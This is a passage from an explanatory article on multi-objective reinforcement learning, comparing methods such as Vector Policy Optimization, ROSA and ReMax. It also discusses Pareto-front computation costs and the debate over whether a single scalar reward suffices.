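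Suppose a model writes one answer at a time and training scores it with random weights that the model can't see. Each answer's average reward is then its total under the average weights. In the example, the average weights are equal, so B earns 6.5, A and C earn 5, and D earns 4.5. The best policy is still to write B every time.

Writing several answers doesn't help by itself either. If the reward is the highest total under fixed equal weights, B with any other behaviour earns 6.5, the same as B twice. Multi-RLVR, the method from *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, instead adds up the totals of all the answers. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' version removes duplicates first, because B twice would otherwise earn 13. B with A or C then earns 11.5, and B with D earns 11. This rewards the model for writing different answers, but not for writing the one that best complements B.

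With random weights and a maximum over the set, an answer earns credit for being best where the others are weak.

### Results on four tasks

The main experiments use models from the open Qwen3 family and four tasks:

- **MuSiQue** gives the model 20 paragraphs and a question whose answer depends on two to four of them. Four components reward citing the right paragraphs, and a fifth measures how closely the answer's words match the correct answer. The final score gives the answer three times the weight of each citation.
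- **Maze** asks for a route through a 9 × 9 grid. The components are reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava. Gold and diamonds lie near opposite corners, and the step limit rules out visiting both corners.
- **EUREQA** hides five names in a chain of clues, with one component for each name.
- **ToolRL** tests calls to software tools, with components for the format, the choice of tool, and the names and values of its arguments.

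The last three tasks weight their components equally in the final score.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared VPO with five other training methods. GRPO uses the final weighting. A random-weights version gives each training example its own hidden weighting. Best-of-k training scores four separate samples under the final weighting and rewards the highest score. MaxRL divides each answer's advantage by the group's average score, so that successes on hard prompts count for more. Multi-RLVR uses the same three-answer format as VPO.

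The table gives best@30 under the final weighting. The untrained model received the ordinary prompt for one answer.

| Method | MuSiQue | Maze | EUREQA | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.423 | 0.714 | 0.153 | 0.123 |
| GRPO | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.236 | 0.925 |
| Random weights | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.237 | 0.907 |
| Best-of-k | 0.802 | 0.577 | 0.237 | 0.954 |
| MaxRL | 0.776 | 0.464 | 0.237 | 0.846 |
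| Multi-RLVR | 0.633 | 0.436 | 0.267 | 0.905 |
| VPO | 0.832 | 0.593 | 0.279 | 0.952 |

VPO beat GRPO on all four tasks. It had the highest score of any trained model on three of them and matched best-of-k training on the fourth, ToolRL. Random weights alone gave almost the same results as GRPO, as the calculation above predicts.

With only three samples, VPO led on none of the tasks. Best-of-k training beat it on MuSiQue (0.757 against 0.742), Maze (0.526 against 0.512) and ToolRL (0.940 against 0.897), and random weights were slightly ahead on EUREQA. These scores come from three answers drawn at random from a pool of 30, which splits up the sets that VPO trains the model to write. When each set was kept together, VPO led on Maze with two or more answers.

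Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. Separate VPO runs on MuSiQue reached 0.832, 0.847 and 0.860. This range of 0.028 is about as large as VPO's 0.030 lead over best-of-k training, but much smaller than its 0.104 lead over GRPO.

### Was the variety useful?

The same pools of 30 answers had the following reward-space diversity.

| Method | MuSiQue | Maze | EUREQA | ToolRL |
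|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.634 | 0.905 | 0.171 | 0.026 |
| GRPO | 0.054 | 0.003 | 0.119 | 0.044 |
| Random weights | 0.061 | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.064 |
| Best-of-k | 0.175 | 0.671 | 0.140 | 0.131 |
| MaxRL | 0.068 | 0.206 | 0.117 | 0.510 |
| Multi-RLVR | 0.814 | 0.187 | 0.526 | 0.308 |
| VPO | 0.587 | 1.006 | 0.512 | 1.297 |

Higher diversity didn't always mean better results. On MuSiQue, Multi-RLVR was more diverse than VPO, but its best@30 was lower than even GRPO's. Multi-RLVR rewards any additional answer that scores above zero, including a mediocre one.

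On ToolRL, VPO was ten times as diverse as best-of-k training but did no better. The four reward components were strongly correlated on this task, so the diversity may largely reflect outright failures. A pool in which four fifths of the responses scored 1 on every component and the rest scored 0 would have a diversity of about 1.3, close to VPO's 1.297.

On MuSiQue, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also counted the different reward vectors in each pool and how many of them earned at least half the maximum score. The untrained model produced an average of 4.04 different vectors, but only 0.88 reached that threshold. GRPO produced 1.33, of which 1.09 reached it, and VPO produced 3.33, of which 2.44 did. VPO thus kept most of the untrained model's variety while increasing the number of vectors that reached the threshold. The closest match to the correct answer among 30 samples scored 0.447 with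 GRPO and 0.678 with VPO.

Ten sets of three contained an average of 3.33 different vectors in total, which suggests that the sets often resembled one another. VPO encourages variety within a response but doesn't require it between responses, so a model that always writes the same optimal set earns the maximum reward.

### The untrained model on Maze

On Maze, the untrained model had a higher best@30 than every trained model, at 0.714. The untrained model overtook GRPO at five samples (0.457 against 0.432) and VPO at ten (0.596 against 0.591).

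The untrained model came close to 0.75, the score for a route that reaches the exit, collects everything near one corner and avoids all the lava. The model trained with GRPO scored 0.432 however many samples it drew, because it gave almost the same route every time. Reaching the exit and avoiding lava is worth 0.5, so in some mazes its route must have crossed lava or missed the exit.

VPO's results also depended on its prompt, which asked for three routes at once. With this prompt, the untrained model's best@30 was only 0.334. VPO raised it to 0.593 but did not fully make up for the loss from changing the format. Training made only three passes over 1,000 mazes, so longer training might have changed the comparison.

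### Testing other explanations

VPO scores three answers per response, so it gets three times as much feedback as GRPO from the same number of responses. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested whether this explains VPO's advantage by giving the other methods 24 responses per prompt on MuSiQue instead of eight. They also tried GDPO, which normalises each reward component separately. The last column shows best@3 averaged over random final weightings.

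| Method | Responses per prompt | best@3 | Average best@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 0.741 | 0.830 |
| GDPO | 8 | 0.737 | 0.832 |
| GRPO | 24 | 0.763 | 0.841 |
| GDPO | 24 | 0.765 | 0.850 |
| Random weights | 24 | 0.755 | 0.839 |
| VPO | 8 | 0.779 | 0.856 |

The extra responses closed more than half of GRPO's best@3 gap with VPO, so more feedback may account for part of VPO's advantage. The test did not include best-of-k training, which had a higher best@3 than VPO in the main experiment.

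Raising the sampling temperature is a simpler way to get varied answers. On MuSiQue, raising it from 0.7 to 1.5 increased the best@30 of both GRPO and VPO by about 0.02, and the gap between them stayed near 0.08. On EUREQA, the same change narrowed the gap from 0.034 to 0.014.

VPO also scored higher when it averaged over several weightings. Its best@30 on MuSiQue was 0.688 with one random weighting per prompt, 0.864 with four, and 0.860 with 100.

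On Maze, the researchers also trained a model with the reward weights in its prompt. It learned to produce one route per maze regardless of the weights, so it scored 0.205 with both three and six samples, whether the prompt contained the final weights or random ones. VPO scored 0.512 with three samples and 0.576 with six.

This is weak evidence against conditioning in general, since the model also did much worse than ordinary GRPO. Each training maze kept the same weighting throughout, so the model never trained on one maze under two weightings and got little signal about what the weights meant. Models trained with MO-ODPO and MOC, the language-model methods described earlier, did learn to respond to weights.

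### Programs and evolutionary search

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 24,269 programming problems, with one reward component for each test case. They evaluated it on 279 later problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming tasks. GRPO solved more problems with a single attempt, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew. VPO's best program passed a larger share of the tests than GRPO's at every number of attempts.

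The next experiment ran both models in OpenEvolve, an open-source program that works like AlphaEvolve and includes earlier test results in later prompts. The problems were hard ones that neither model had solved in 30 attempts. Each model wrote about 600 programs per problem over 200 rounds. The VPO-trained model kept finding new solutions, while the GRPO-trained model stopped improving early.

This is the most direct evidence that VPO's variety helps a search that builds on earlier results. But VPO had a head start. With 30 ordinary samples, its best programs passed an average of 44% of the tests on these problems, compared with 26% for GRPO's. The comparison covers only 32 of the 50 selected problems, because the researchers left out those for which either run was incomplete. One search of 600 programs also can't establish Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' claim that VPO can solve problems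 that GRPO models "cannot solve at all".

### When the advantage disappears

VPO's typical answer is somewhat worse than GRPO's. In separate runs on MuSiQue, a single answer scored 0.735 on average for GRPO and 0.663 for VPO. GRPO is the better choice for someone who wants one answer and has no program to choose among several.

VPO also needs reward components that rank answers differently. If the components always rise and fall together, the same answer scores highest under every weighting, and VPO becomes ordinary best-of-three training. To test such a case, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat prompts, with five closely related quality scores from one reward model. The next table compares the average correlation between components in VPO's answers with VPO's lead over GRPO in best@16.

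| Task | Correlation | VPO's lead over GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.39 | 0.161 |
| MuSiQue | 0.13 | 0.096 |
| EUREQA | 0.03 | 0.036 |
| ToolRL | 0.86 | 0.027 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.95 | −0.004 |

On UltraFeedback, a single VPO answer scored 0.700, no better than before training, while GRPO reached 0.741. With 50 samples, VPO nearly matched GRPO, at 0.776 against 0.779. Low correlation between reward components doesn't guarantee a large gain, since VPO had only a small lead on EUREQA, where the components were least correlated. The correlations were also measured on trained models, so a designer couldn't have used them to predict the result.

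### When the right reward is uncertain

VPO draws random weights even though the final weighting is known. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* presents ROSA (randomized objectives, set actions), a method for cases where the right reward function is unknown. ROSA takes the best reward among n independent answers under each possible reward function, then averages across the functions, as in the earlier example with three reward functions.

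Suppose two reward functions have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and each accepts a different answer. If the policy gives the first answer with probability p and the second otherwise, its objective is

0.8(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) + 0.2(1 − pⁿ)

At the maximum, a small increase in p gains as much from the first term as it loses from the second, so

0.8(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.2pⁿ⁻¹, or p/(1 − p) = 4^(1/(n − 1))

With two samples, the ratio is 4 to 1 and p is 80%. With five, the ratio is the square root of 2, and p is about 59%.

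| Samples | Share of the first answer | Chance that at least one sample is right | Chance that a single sample is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 84% | 68% |
| 5 | 59% | 98% | 55% |
| 10 | 54% | 99.9% | 52% |

The general formula covers any number of reward functions that each accept a different answer. If αᵢ is the probability of function i and the policy keeps the k most probable answers, it gives answer i with probability

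pᵢ = 1 − (k − 1)αᵢ^(−1/(n − 1)) / Σⱼ αⱼ^(−1/(n − 1))

Here k is the largest number for which all these probabilities are positive. When the functions are equally probable, every kept answer gets the same share whenever n is at least 2.

This diversity doesn't lower expected reward when the reward functions are equally probable, because every mixture of accepted answers then has the same expected reward. Although the paper presents the diversity as not reducing expected reward, it does in the example, where training for the best of two lowers the chance that a single answer is right from 80% to 68%.

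### ReMax and exploration

For single-step tasks, ROSA's objective has the same form as ReMax, which dates from a 2022 preprint. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) develops ReMax as a way to make agents explore, based on the idea that an agent has a reason to try an uncertain action only if it will get another chance.

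Suppose one action always gives a reward of 2. Another has a 10% chance of always giving 10 and otherwise always gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which. The second action's expected reward is only 1, so an agent with one try should avoid it. With two tries, the best policy under ReMax chooses it 31% of the time. An entropy bonus would respond only to the average rewards, so it would treat the second action like one that always gives 1.

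For games and other long tasks, Nishimori and colleagues built ReMax into PPO and let the number of tries be fractional. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, the new algorithm did better than PPO with an entropy bonus, and between 1.2 and 1.4 tries worked best. On Craftax, a large survival game, it earned 11.87% of the maximum reward, about the same as PPO with the bonus (11.66% to 11.85%) and more than PPO without it (9.31%).

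ReMax uses varied behaviour to find one good policy rather than to keep several. Once the agent has learned the rewards, the best policy is again to choose the best action every time. In ROSA, uncertainty about the rewards can be permanent, for example because users want different things, and in that case the optimal policy stays varied.

### Conflicting preferences, answer lengths and unreliable judges

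The ROSA paper first tests its method on preferences that cancel out. A small network writes a list of whole numbers. One reward function gives 1 if every number has the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and −1 if every number has the opposite parity. A second function gives the reverse, and both give 0 to mixed lists. The two rewards average to zero for every list, so ordinary training learned nothing. Under ROSA, a pair with one list of each kind earns 1, because each function gives 1 to one of the lists. The network trained with ROSA learned to write both kinds, each about half the time. The test shows that averaging can hide conflicting preferences, but the rewards cancel exactly, so any method that relies on the average is certain to fail.

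In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on maths problems with four reward functions. Each rewarded only correct answers within a different length range, from under 400 characters to over 4,000. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges with the same overall accuracy.

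Longer answers weren't necessarily more helpful. In one published example, the model's short answer simplified (1 + 2i)6 − 3i in 196 characters. Its long answer used 4,245 characters, repeating the same calculation several times and adding general remarks about complex numbers. The reward functions measured length, so the model could satisfy them by padding its answer instead of explaining the solution differently.

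Another experiment gave each maths problem eight judges, of whom six, three or one had the correct answer. The model wasn't told which judges to trust. ROSA was more robust to wrong judges than ordinary training and two cautious methods, one using the lowest of the eight rewards and the other subtracting their standard deviation from their average. After training with unreliable judges, ROSA also had a higher pass@k on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Producing several judges' answers is useful if something can later identify the correct one, as the evaluation does here.

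### Writing a set or sampling separately

VPO's objective is a special case of ROSA's in which each random weighting acts as a reward function. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) similarly describes the method of Onoda and colleagues as ReMax with equally probable criteria. VPO and ROSA differ mainly in how the model produces answers and which answers get credit.

A model that writes two behaviours in sequence can follow B with D, but a policy that samples them independently will sometimes repeat itself. On the five behaviours, the best policy for two independent samples gives A 11% of the time, B 70% and D 19%. Nearly half its pairs are B twice, and its average reward is 6.66, compared with 7.17 for a model that always writes B and D together.

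VPO's optimum is a set of answers, and the model can write the same set every time, whereas ROSA's is a probability distribution over single answers, so users get variety whenever they draw several samples with an ordinary prompt.

Independent sampling makes it easier to assign credit. Under each reward function, ROSA credits an answer with the amount the group's best reward would drop if that answer were removed, as in best-of-k training. In a group of B, D and E, using VPO's random weights, B gets a credit of 2.10, D gets 0.67 and E gets nothing. VPO gives all three the same credit, so E becomes more likely whenever its set does better than the others. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest crediting each answer separately as an extension.

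ROSA learns more slowly with many samples, because several are often equally good and then none of them gets credit. The paper suggests using at least two samples and fewer than twice the number of reward functions. A softened maximum, which also gives some weight to samples below the maximum, reduces the problem.

Writing answers in sequence also requires the model to follow a strict format, and large sets need long responses. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that independent attempts generally worked better than successive ones on maths and programming problems. Their evidence suggests that reduced exploration is a main cause, because a model that can see its earlier answers tends to stay close to them. VPO trains against this tendency, though the untrained models in its experiments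 didn't always show it. Asking them for three answers in one response lowered best@30 on Maze, EUREQA and ToolRL, but raised it on MuSiQue from 0.423 to 0.506.

Neither paper compares the two approaches directly. VPO's closest competitor, best-of-k training, samples answers independently and uses only the final weights, so it differs from VPO in two ways. A version with independent samples and random weights would show how much of VPO's gain depends on writing the answers together.

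## What does keeping several behaviours cost?

Having a model write three answers in each response roughly triples the text to generate and score. Training a separate policy for every weighting can take thousands of times as much computation as training one. How fast the computation grows depends mainly on how many trade-offs a method tries to cover and how many objectives it scores.

### How many policies can be on the front?

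A problem with S states and A actions has A^S deterministic policies. Five states and five actions give 3,125 policies, while eight states and seven actions give 5,764,801.

Sometimes every policy is on the Pareto front. Suppose a system passes through 20 rooms, and in each room it must give a reward to one of two objectives. The reward is 1 in the first room and doubles in every room after that. Each of the 1,048,576 policies divides the same total differently between the objectives, so none dominates another. If the system may act at random and only average rewards matter, two policies are enough, because mixing the two that give everything to one objective produces every other trade-off.

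Mixing doesn't always shorten the list this much. In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) construct problems with n states and two objectives, which are the chances of reaching each of two target states. The number of corners on the front grows at least as fast as n raised to a multiple of log n, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

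An algorithm can also take a long time even when the final front is small. *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters* (2017) describes a worst case in which the algorithm collects exponentially many candidate policies before a few Pareto-optimal ones dominate them all. According to *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision* (2020), recent learning methods therefore either avoid approximating the full front or are tested only on limited problems, such as ones without chance events.

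### Settling for an approximate front

An ε-approximate front is a set that contains, for every achievable result, a member within a factor of 1 + ε of it on every objective. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis prove in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* that a fairly small front of this kind always exists. They divide each objective's range into intervals whose upper end is 1 + ε times the lower end, and keep one result from each box that these intervals form.

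In the 20 rooms, with ε = 0.1, the scores from 1 to 1,048,575 fall into 146 intervals, and a score of zero needs one more. Two results in the same interval for the first objective have first scores that differ by at most 10%, so the set can keep just the one with the higher second score. At most 147 policies can therefore represent more than a million. With the same range of scores, the limit rises to 147², or 21,609, for three objectives and to about 467 million for five. This limit grows slowly as the scores get larger but exponentially with the number of objectives.

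Finding the set can be much harder than proving that it exists. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that if the possible results form a convex set and the objectives are linear, approximating the front is essentially no harder than approximating the best solution for one objective. The average returns of stochastic policies meet this condition. Deterministic policies form a discrete set, where even two objectives can make a problem NP-hard. If the rooms offered arbitrary rewards and a designer wanted the highest first score with at least 1,000 on the second, finding the best deterministic policy would be the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. If the policy could choose at random, linear programming would solve the problem efficiently. Ruling out randomness can therefore make the search slower as well as remove some trade-offs.

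Etessami and colleagues use linear programming to compute an approximate front in time polynomial in the size of the decision process and in 1/ε. For long-run averages, *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) gives an exponential-time method for describing the exact front. Approximating it takes time polynomial in the size of the process but exponential in the number of objectives. Checking whether some policy achieves a given set of average scores takes only polynomial time, so a designer who already knows the required scores doesn't need to compute the front.

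Calculating the front exactly may also have little practical benefit. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012) points out that the usual way of calculating each point is approximate, so listing every face of the front wouldn't make the result exact. A limit on what is still missing is more useful. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that calculates, at every step, an upper bound on the distance to any Pareto-optimal solution it hasn't yet found, so a designer can stop once that bound is small enough.

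Some problems have a structure that greatly reduces the number of policies to search. Luo and Pappas study a sensor that saves energy by transmitting selectively. They prove that every corner of the front is a threshold policy, which switches between silence and transmission at a single cut-off. With 50 states and two actions, there are about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies but only 51 possible cut-offs.

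### The running time of the exact algorithm

For problems without such a structure, the corner-to-corner algorithm by Li and colleagues finds the exact front. After solving one weighted problem, it evaluates S(A − 1) neighbouring policies at each of the N corners, discards the dominated ones and finds the adjoining faces. Writing C for the cost of each step, the running time is proportional to

C_solve + N × (S(A − 1) × C_evaluate + C_discard + C_faces)

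Optimistic linear support, the earlier method that trains at corner weights, solves a new weighted problem for each corner. It also compares each new result with the earlier ones, which adds a term that grows as N².

Evaluating the neighbours uses up much of the time saved by solving only one weighted problem. With 50 states (S) and 20 actions (A), each corner has 950 neighbours. Li and colleagues estimate that evaluating all the neighbours of one corner takes time roughly proportional to S⁴A, which is also the main term in their estimate for solving one weighted problem when there are more states than actions. Most of the speed-up must therefore come from not having to calculate new weights, a step that becomes slow with many corners and objectives.

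Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on problems with five or eight states. With three objectives and five to seven actions, it found every face of the true front. The running time of a brute-force search over all deterministic policies rose exponentially with the number of actions. With four objectives, optimistic linear support slowed sharply after small increases in the number of states or actions, while the new algorithm slowed much less. Li and colleagues plot these times but don't give a single speed-up factor.

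On larger random problems, with three objectives and 10 to 50 states, the number of corners grew roughly in proportion to S³A. Doubling the number of states would then give eight times as many corners, twice as many neighbours per corner, and evaluations that each take about eight times as long. The total running time would rise about 128-fold, which is still far from exponential growth. However, the algorithm needs a complete description of the environment. A robot that has to learn by trial and error doesn't have one, so it can't evaluate 950 neighbouring policies exactly.

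### Adding objectives

Learning methods often try a grid of weights instead. With d objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, there are (d + 9)! / (10! × (d − 1)!) weightings, one for each way to divide ten equal parts among the objectives. The last column of the table below assumes that every score is random and independent of the others.

| Objectives | Weightings | Weightings with no zeros | Non-dominated among 100 random results |
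|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 66 | 36 | 14 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 126 | 44 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 1 | 94 |

At 5 million steps per run, covering the grid would take 55 million steps for two objectives and about 462 billion for ten. Coverage with ten objectives would still be poor, because only one of the 92,378 weightings gives every objective some weight, and it weights them all equally.

Dominance also stops being a useful filter as objectives are added, because a weaker result has to be better on only one of them to avoid being dominated. If the objectives are independent, the chance that one of two random results dominates the other is 50% with two objectives, 6% with five and 0.2% with ten. With many objectives, an archive of non-dominated results therefore accepts nearly everything, including mediocre results that do well on one objective. An evolutionary algorithm such as NSGA-II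 must then rely mostly on its second criterion, crowding distance, which favours isolated results over good ones. Real objectives are seldom independent. Fewer results are non-dominated if the objectives tend to rise and fall together, and even more are if they conflict.

Computing exact hypervolume also becomes slow as the number of objectives grows. With two objectives, the region that 100 results dominate splits into 100 strips. With more objectives, the simplest method divides every axis at each result's score and checks every cell of the resulting grid, which has up to a million cells for three objectives and 10²⁰ for ten. Better algorithms check far fewer cells, but the running time of known exact methods still grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Random sampling gives a quick estimate instead. If a program draws 10,000 random points from a box and counts how many the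 set dominates, the standard error is at most half a percentage point of the box's volume, whatever the number of objectives.

Differences in hypervolume also look larger when there are many objectives, because the measure multiplies the scores together. On the building task, which has nine objectives, Ambadkar and colleagues report that D³PO's hypervolume is 22% higher than C-MORL's. Since the reference point is zero on every objective, raising all of C-MORL's scores by 2.2% would close that gap. The two methods differ by 1.7% in expected utility.

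### Comparing training budgets

Suppose a designer wants a language model to cover three objectives, and each training run generates T responses. The next table compares four approaches.

| Approach | Runs | Responses | Reward scores | Models to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run for each of 66 weightings | 66 | 66T | up to 198T | 66 |
| Averaging one specialist per objective | 3 | 3T | 3T | 3 |
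| One model with the weights in its prompt | 1 | T | 3T | 1 |
| Three answers in each response | 1 | T, about three times as long | 9T | 1 |

Averaging specialists takes no more scoring than a single conditioned model, because each specialist is scored only on its own reward, but it takes three times as many responses. The last approach produces a varied pool for one final weighting rather than a model that users can steer, so its requirements aren't directly comparable with those of the others.

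The extra scores may require no more computation. When a reward is the share of tests a program passes, the trainer already runs every test and only has to keep the separate results. VPO's 100 random weightings per response add only simple arithmetic. But if each objective has its own neural reward model, each extra score requires running another network.

He and colleagues say that training MOC, their conditioned model, takes resources comparable to ordinary training on one reward. MOC balances a weighted sum against a penalty for missing the requested trade-off. Finding the best balance directly would require a separate backward pass through the model for each objective and one more for the penalty, followed by a calculation over all the model's parameters. They instead use an upper bound based on each objective's advantage, which the algorithm has already estimated, and a short formula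 then gives the balance. They also use LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model, and fit the training of a 7-billion-parameter model onto a single A6000 graphics processor.

Similar compute per update doesn't guarantee similar total compute, because a conditioned model has more to learn. In Gupta and colleagues' summarisation experiment, it covered only a small part of the range after one pass through the data. If it needed three times as many updates, it would generate as many responses as the three specialists combined.

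### What counts as equal compute?

In robot control, Ambadkar and colleagues gave every method the same number of steps of experience, 5 million on tasks with continuous actions and 2 million on tasks with discrete actions. They also report using the same network size and PPO settings. The equal limit is demanding for methods that train a population of policies. If C-MORL divided 5 million steps evenly among 200 policies, each would get only 25,000. In practice, it starts new policies from trained ones, so they share much of their experience.

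The methods had the same limit on training steps, but their running times differed. GPI-LS, which also trains many policies, didn't finish any of the continuous tasks within five days. PG-MORL, MORL/D and PreCo also took more than five days on the building task with nine objectives. PreCo solves an extra optimisation problem at every update to reconcile conflicting gradients. Comparing methods at equal steps is fairer for a physical robot, where experience is slow and expensive to collect, but total computing time matters more in a fast simulator.

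C-MORL's original results reportedly used a larger budget, and it is uncertain whether all the other methods ran under the equal budget.

The main VPO experiments compared methods using the same number of responses but not the same number of scored answers. Giving GRPO three times as many responses narrowed the gap with VPO but did not close it. In MOC's comparison with separately trained models, the separate models had the advantage, because five runs as long as MOC's single run would have used five times as much training.

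### What the parameter savings mean

Ambadkar and colleagues also compare how much the methods have to store, including each policy's critic. All the networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, so one can calculate from the totals how many policies C-MORL kept.

| Task | D³PO parameters | C-MORL parameters | C-MORL policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 objectives | 10,632 | 1,361,052 | 132 |
| Hopper, 3 objectives | 10,825 | 2,062,200 | 200 |
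| Ant, 2 objectives | 23,314 | 3,770,852 | 164 |
| Ant, 3 objectives | 23,507 | 735,776 | 32 |
| Humanoid, 2 objectives | 55,588 | 1,326,408 | 24 |
| Building, 9 objectives | 16,887 | 3,043,000 | 200 |

D³PO needs 96% to more than 99% fewer parameters than C-MORL. Its single network is 1% to 11% larger than one of C-MORL's, because it has a few extra inputs for the weights and a few extra outputs for the separate objectives. The saving therefore depends almost entirely on how many policies C-MORL stored, up to its limit of 200.

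The saving hardly matters for these robots, since the largest C-MORL collection takes up 14.4 megabytes. It matters far more for language models, because a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and 66 separate copies would take up 924 gigabytes. Storing one base model with a small LoRA addition for each weighting would avoid most of this.

On the building task, Ambadkar and colleagues found more than 2,000 distinct weightings for which a single D³PO network produced Pareto-optimal results. That is ten times C-MORL's limit, but it is weak evidence of variety because, with nine objectives, about 89 of 100 random results would be non-dominated.

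### Costs before and after training

Each objective also needs a reward that measures it properly. He and colleagues describe the usual procedure for language models, in which people choose the better of two answers and a reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. Training maximises

log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

where r is the score and σ converts the difference into a probability. An answer that wins on humour may lose on helpfulness, so each objective needs its own judgements. He and colleagues list the lack of preference data among MOC's advantages, but this applies only to training the policy. Someone must still have collected the data behind the reward models.

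Checking the reward models becomes more important as their number grows. Suppose each one mistakenly gives its top score to 2% of answers, independently of the others. With ten reward models, about 18% of answers would get at least one undeserved top score. In a weighted sum, accurate scores from the other nine models can outweigh the mistake. With a Pareto front, an answer with one top score can be dominated only by answers that match that score, so an archive would keep many of these mistakes.

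The rewards also need comparable scales. Li and colleagues note that an objective measured in much larger numbers can dominate the total even with a small weight. If one reward runs from 0 to 1,000 and another from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.01 and 0.99, the first can contribute up to 10 points and the second at most 0.99. Computing the Pareto front first avoids this problem because Pareto dominance doesn't depend on scale, but someone still has to choose a policy from the front.

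If the user can state weights for the objectives, a program can choose a policy. Otherwise the user has to compare behaviours. With two objectives, the policies on the front form a line from one extreme to the other, and a user with consistent preferences could find the best of 200 in about eight comparisons by repeatedly halving the range. With nine objectives, the policies don't form a line, so the user can't search this way. Watching each of 200 policies for one minute would take more than three hours.

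With a varied pool of answers, the extra computation recurs with every request. To benefit from best@30, a program has to generate and score 30 answers each time.

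## When does one weighted reward do as well or better?

If a designer knows the weights, wants a weighted sum and will use only one solution, combining the rewards before training loses nothing. The task is then ordinary reinforcement learning on one reward, as *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) stresses that this approach requires knowing how a particular person or application combines the objectives.

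Training for trade-offs that nobody will use can make performance worse. Vector Policy Optimization gave worse single answers than GRPO, and its advantage disappeared when the reward components rose and fell together. A designer who only wants variety among equally good answers can use the single-reward remedies described earlier, such as dividing each reward by the answer's frequency.

### The dispute over scalar reward

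Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. They define reward as a single number and state that it can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". In their example, a squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it stored them and keep other squirrels from stealing them, so one simple goal leads to many abilities.

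In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that a single numerical reward may be enough for some abilities, such as imitation, but argue that it is not enough for intelligence in general. They argue that no single signal could combine an animal's hunger and pain, because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait. They also object that a weighted sum can miss trade-offs in concave parts of the Pareto front, and that no single number can represent a lexicographic order.

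Their argument about changing goals matters more in practice. Suppose the weight on the first objective falls from 0.5 to 0.2. An agent that stored reward vectors can immediately calculate that D now earns 7.2 and B earns 5.6. An agent that stored only the old totals, 4.5 for D and 6.5 for B, has to learn again.

The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues ask whether maximising some reward would produce intelligent abilities, and they distinguish this idea from the older hypothesis that rewards can represent all goals. A goal that no single reward can express would refute the older hypothesis but not theirs.

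An agent with several drives doesn't necessarily need several rewards. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that a fixed rule can combine many drives into one number, and that the state can include whatever changes their importance. For example, the reward for eating could depend on how hungry the animal is.

Limits on averages are a more serious obstacle, according to the same paper. Suppose foraging brings one unit of food a day at a 2% risk of death, and the animal can accept an average risk of 1%. It should forage on half of all days. If the reward is food minus λ for each percentage point of risk, foraging earns 1 − 2λ. The best policy is then to forage every day when λ is below 0.5 and never when it is above. At exactly 0.5 every policy ties, so foraging on half of all days scores no better than any other policy.

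### Which tasks can one reward express?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define a multi-objective task as a ranking of all policies based on their expected returns on each objective. A single reward expresses the task if it ranks every pair of policies the same way. They prove that if any reward for states and actions can express the task, some weighted sum of the original rewards can too, so in this sense one reward can express only linear trade-offs.

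Suppose, for example, that we rank B, D and the earlier mixture of the two by the lower of their two average scores. The mixture gets 6, more than B or D alone. Under any single reward, the mixture's expected reward lies between those of B and D, so it can't exceed both, and no single reward can reproduce this ranking.

Skalse and Abate show that three other common objectives fail in the same way, except in degenerate cases: lexicographic order, counting how many objectives reach a threshold, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another. The result for lexicographic order is consistent with the earlier point that a large enough weight on the top objective selects the right policy in a finite process, because selecting the best policy is easier than ranking them all. Two policies can be almost equal on the top objective and far apart on the lower one, so any positive weight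 on the lower objective ranks some pairs in the wrong order.

The strict definition requires the reward to reproduce the full ranking of policies, but a task can be defined more loosely. If the task is to produce one particular deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward always makes that policy optimal. A reward of 1 for C and 0 for everything else would work. Skalse and Abate prefer the full ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. Rewarding only C also requires the designer to know in advance that C is the answer.

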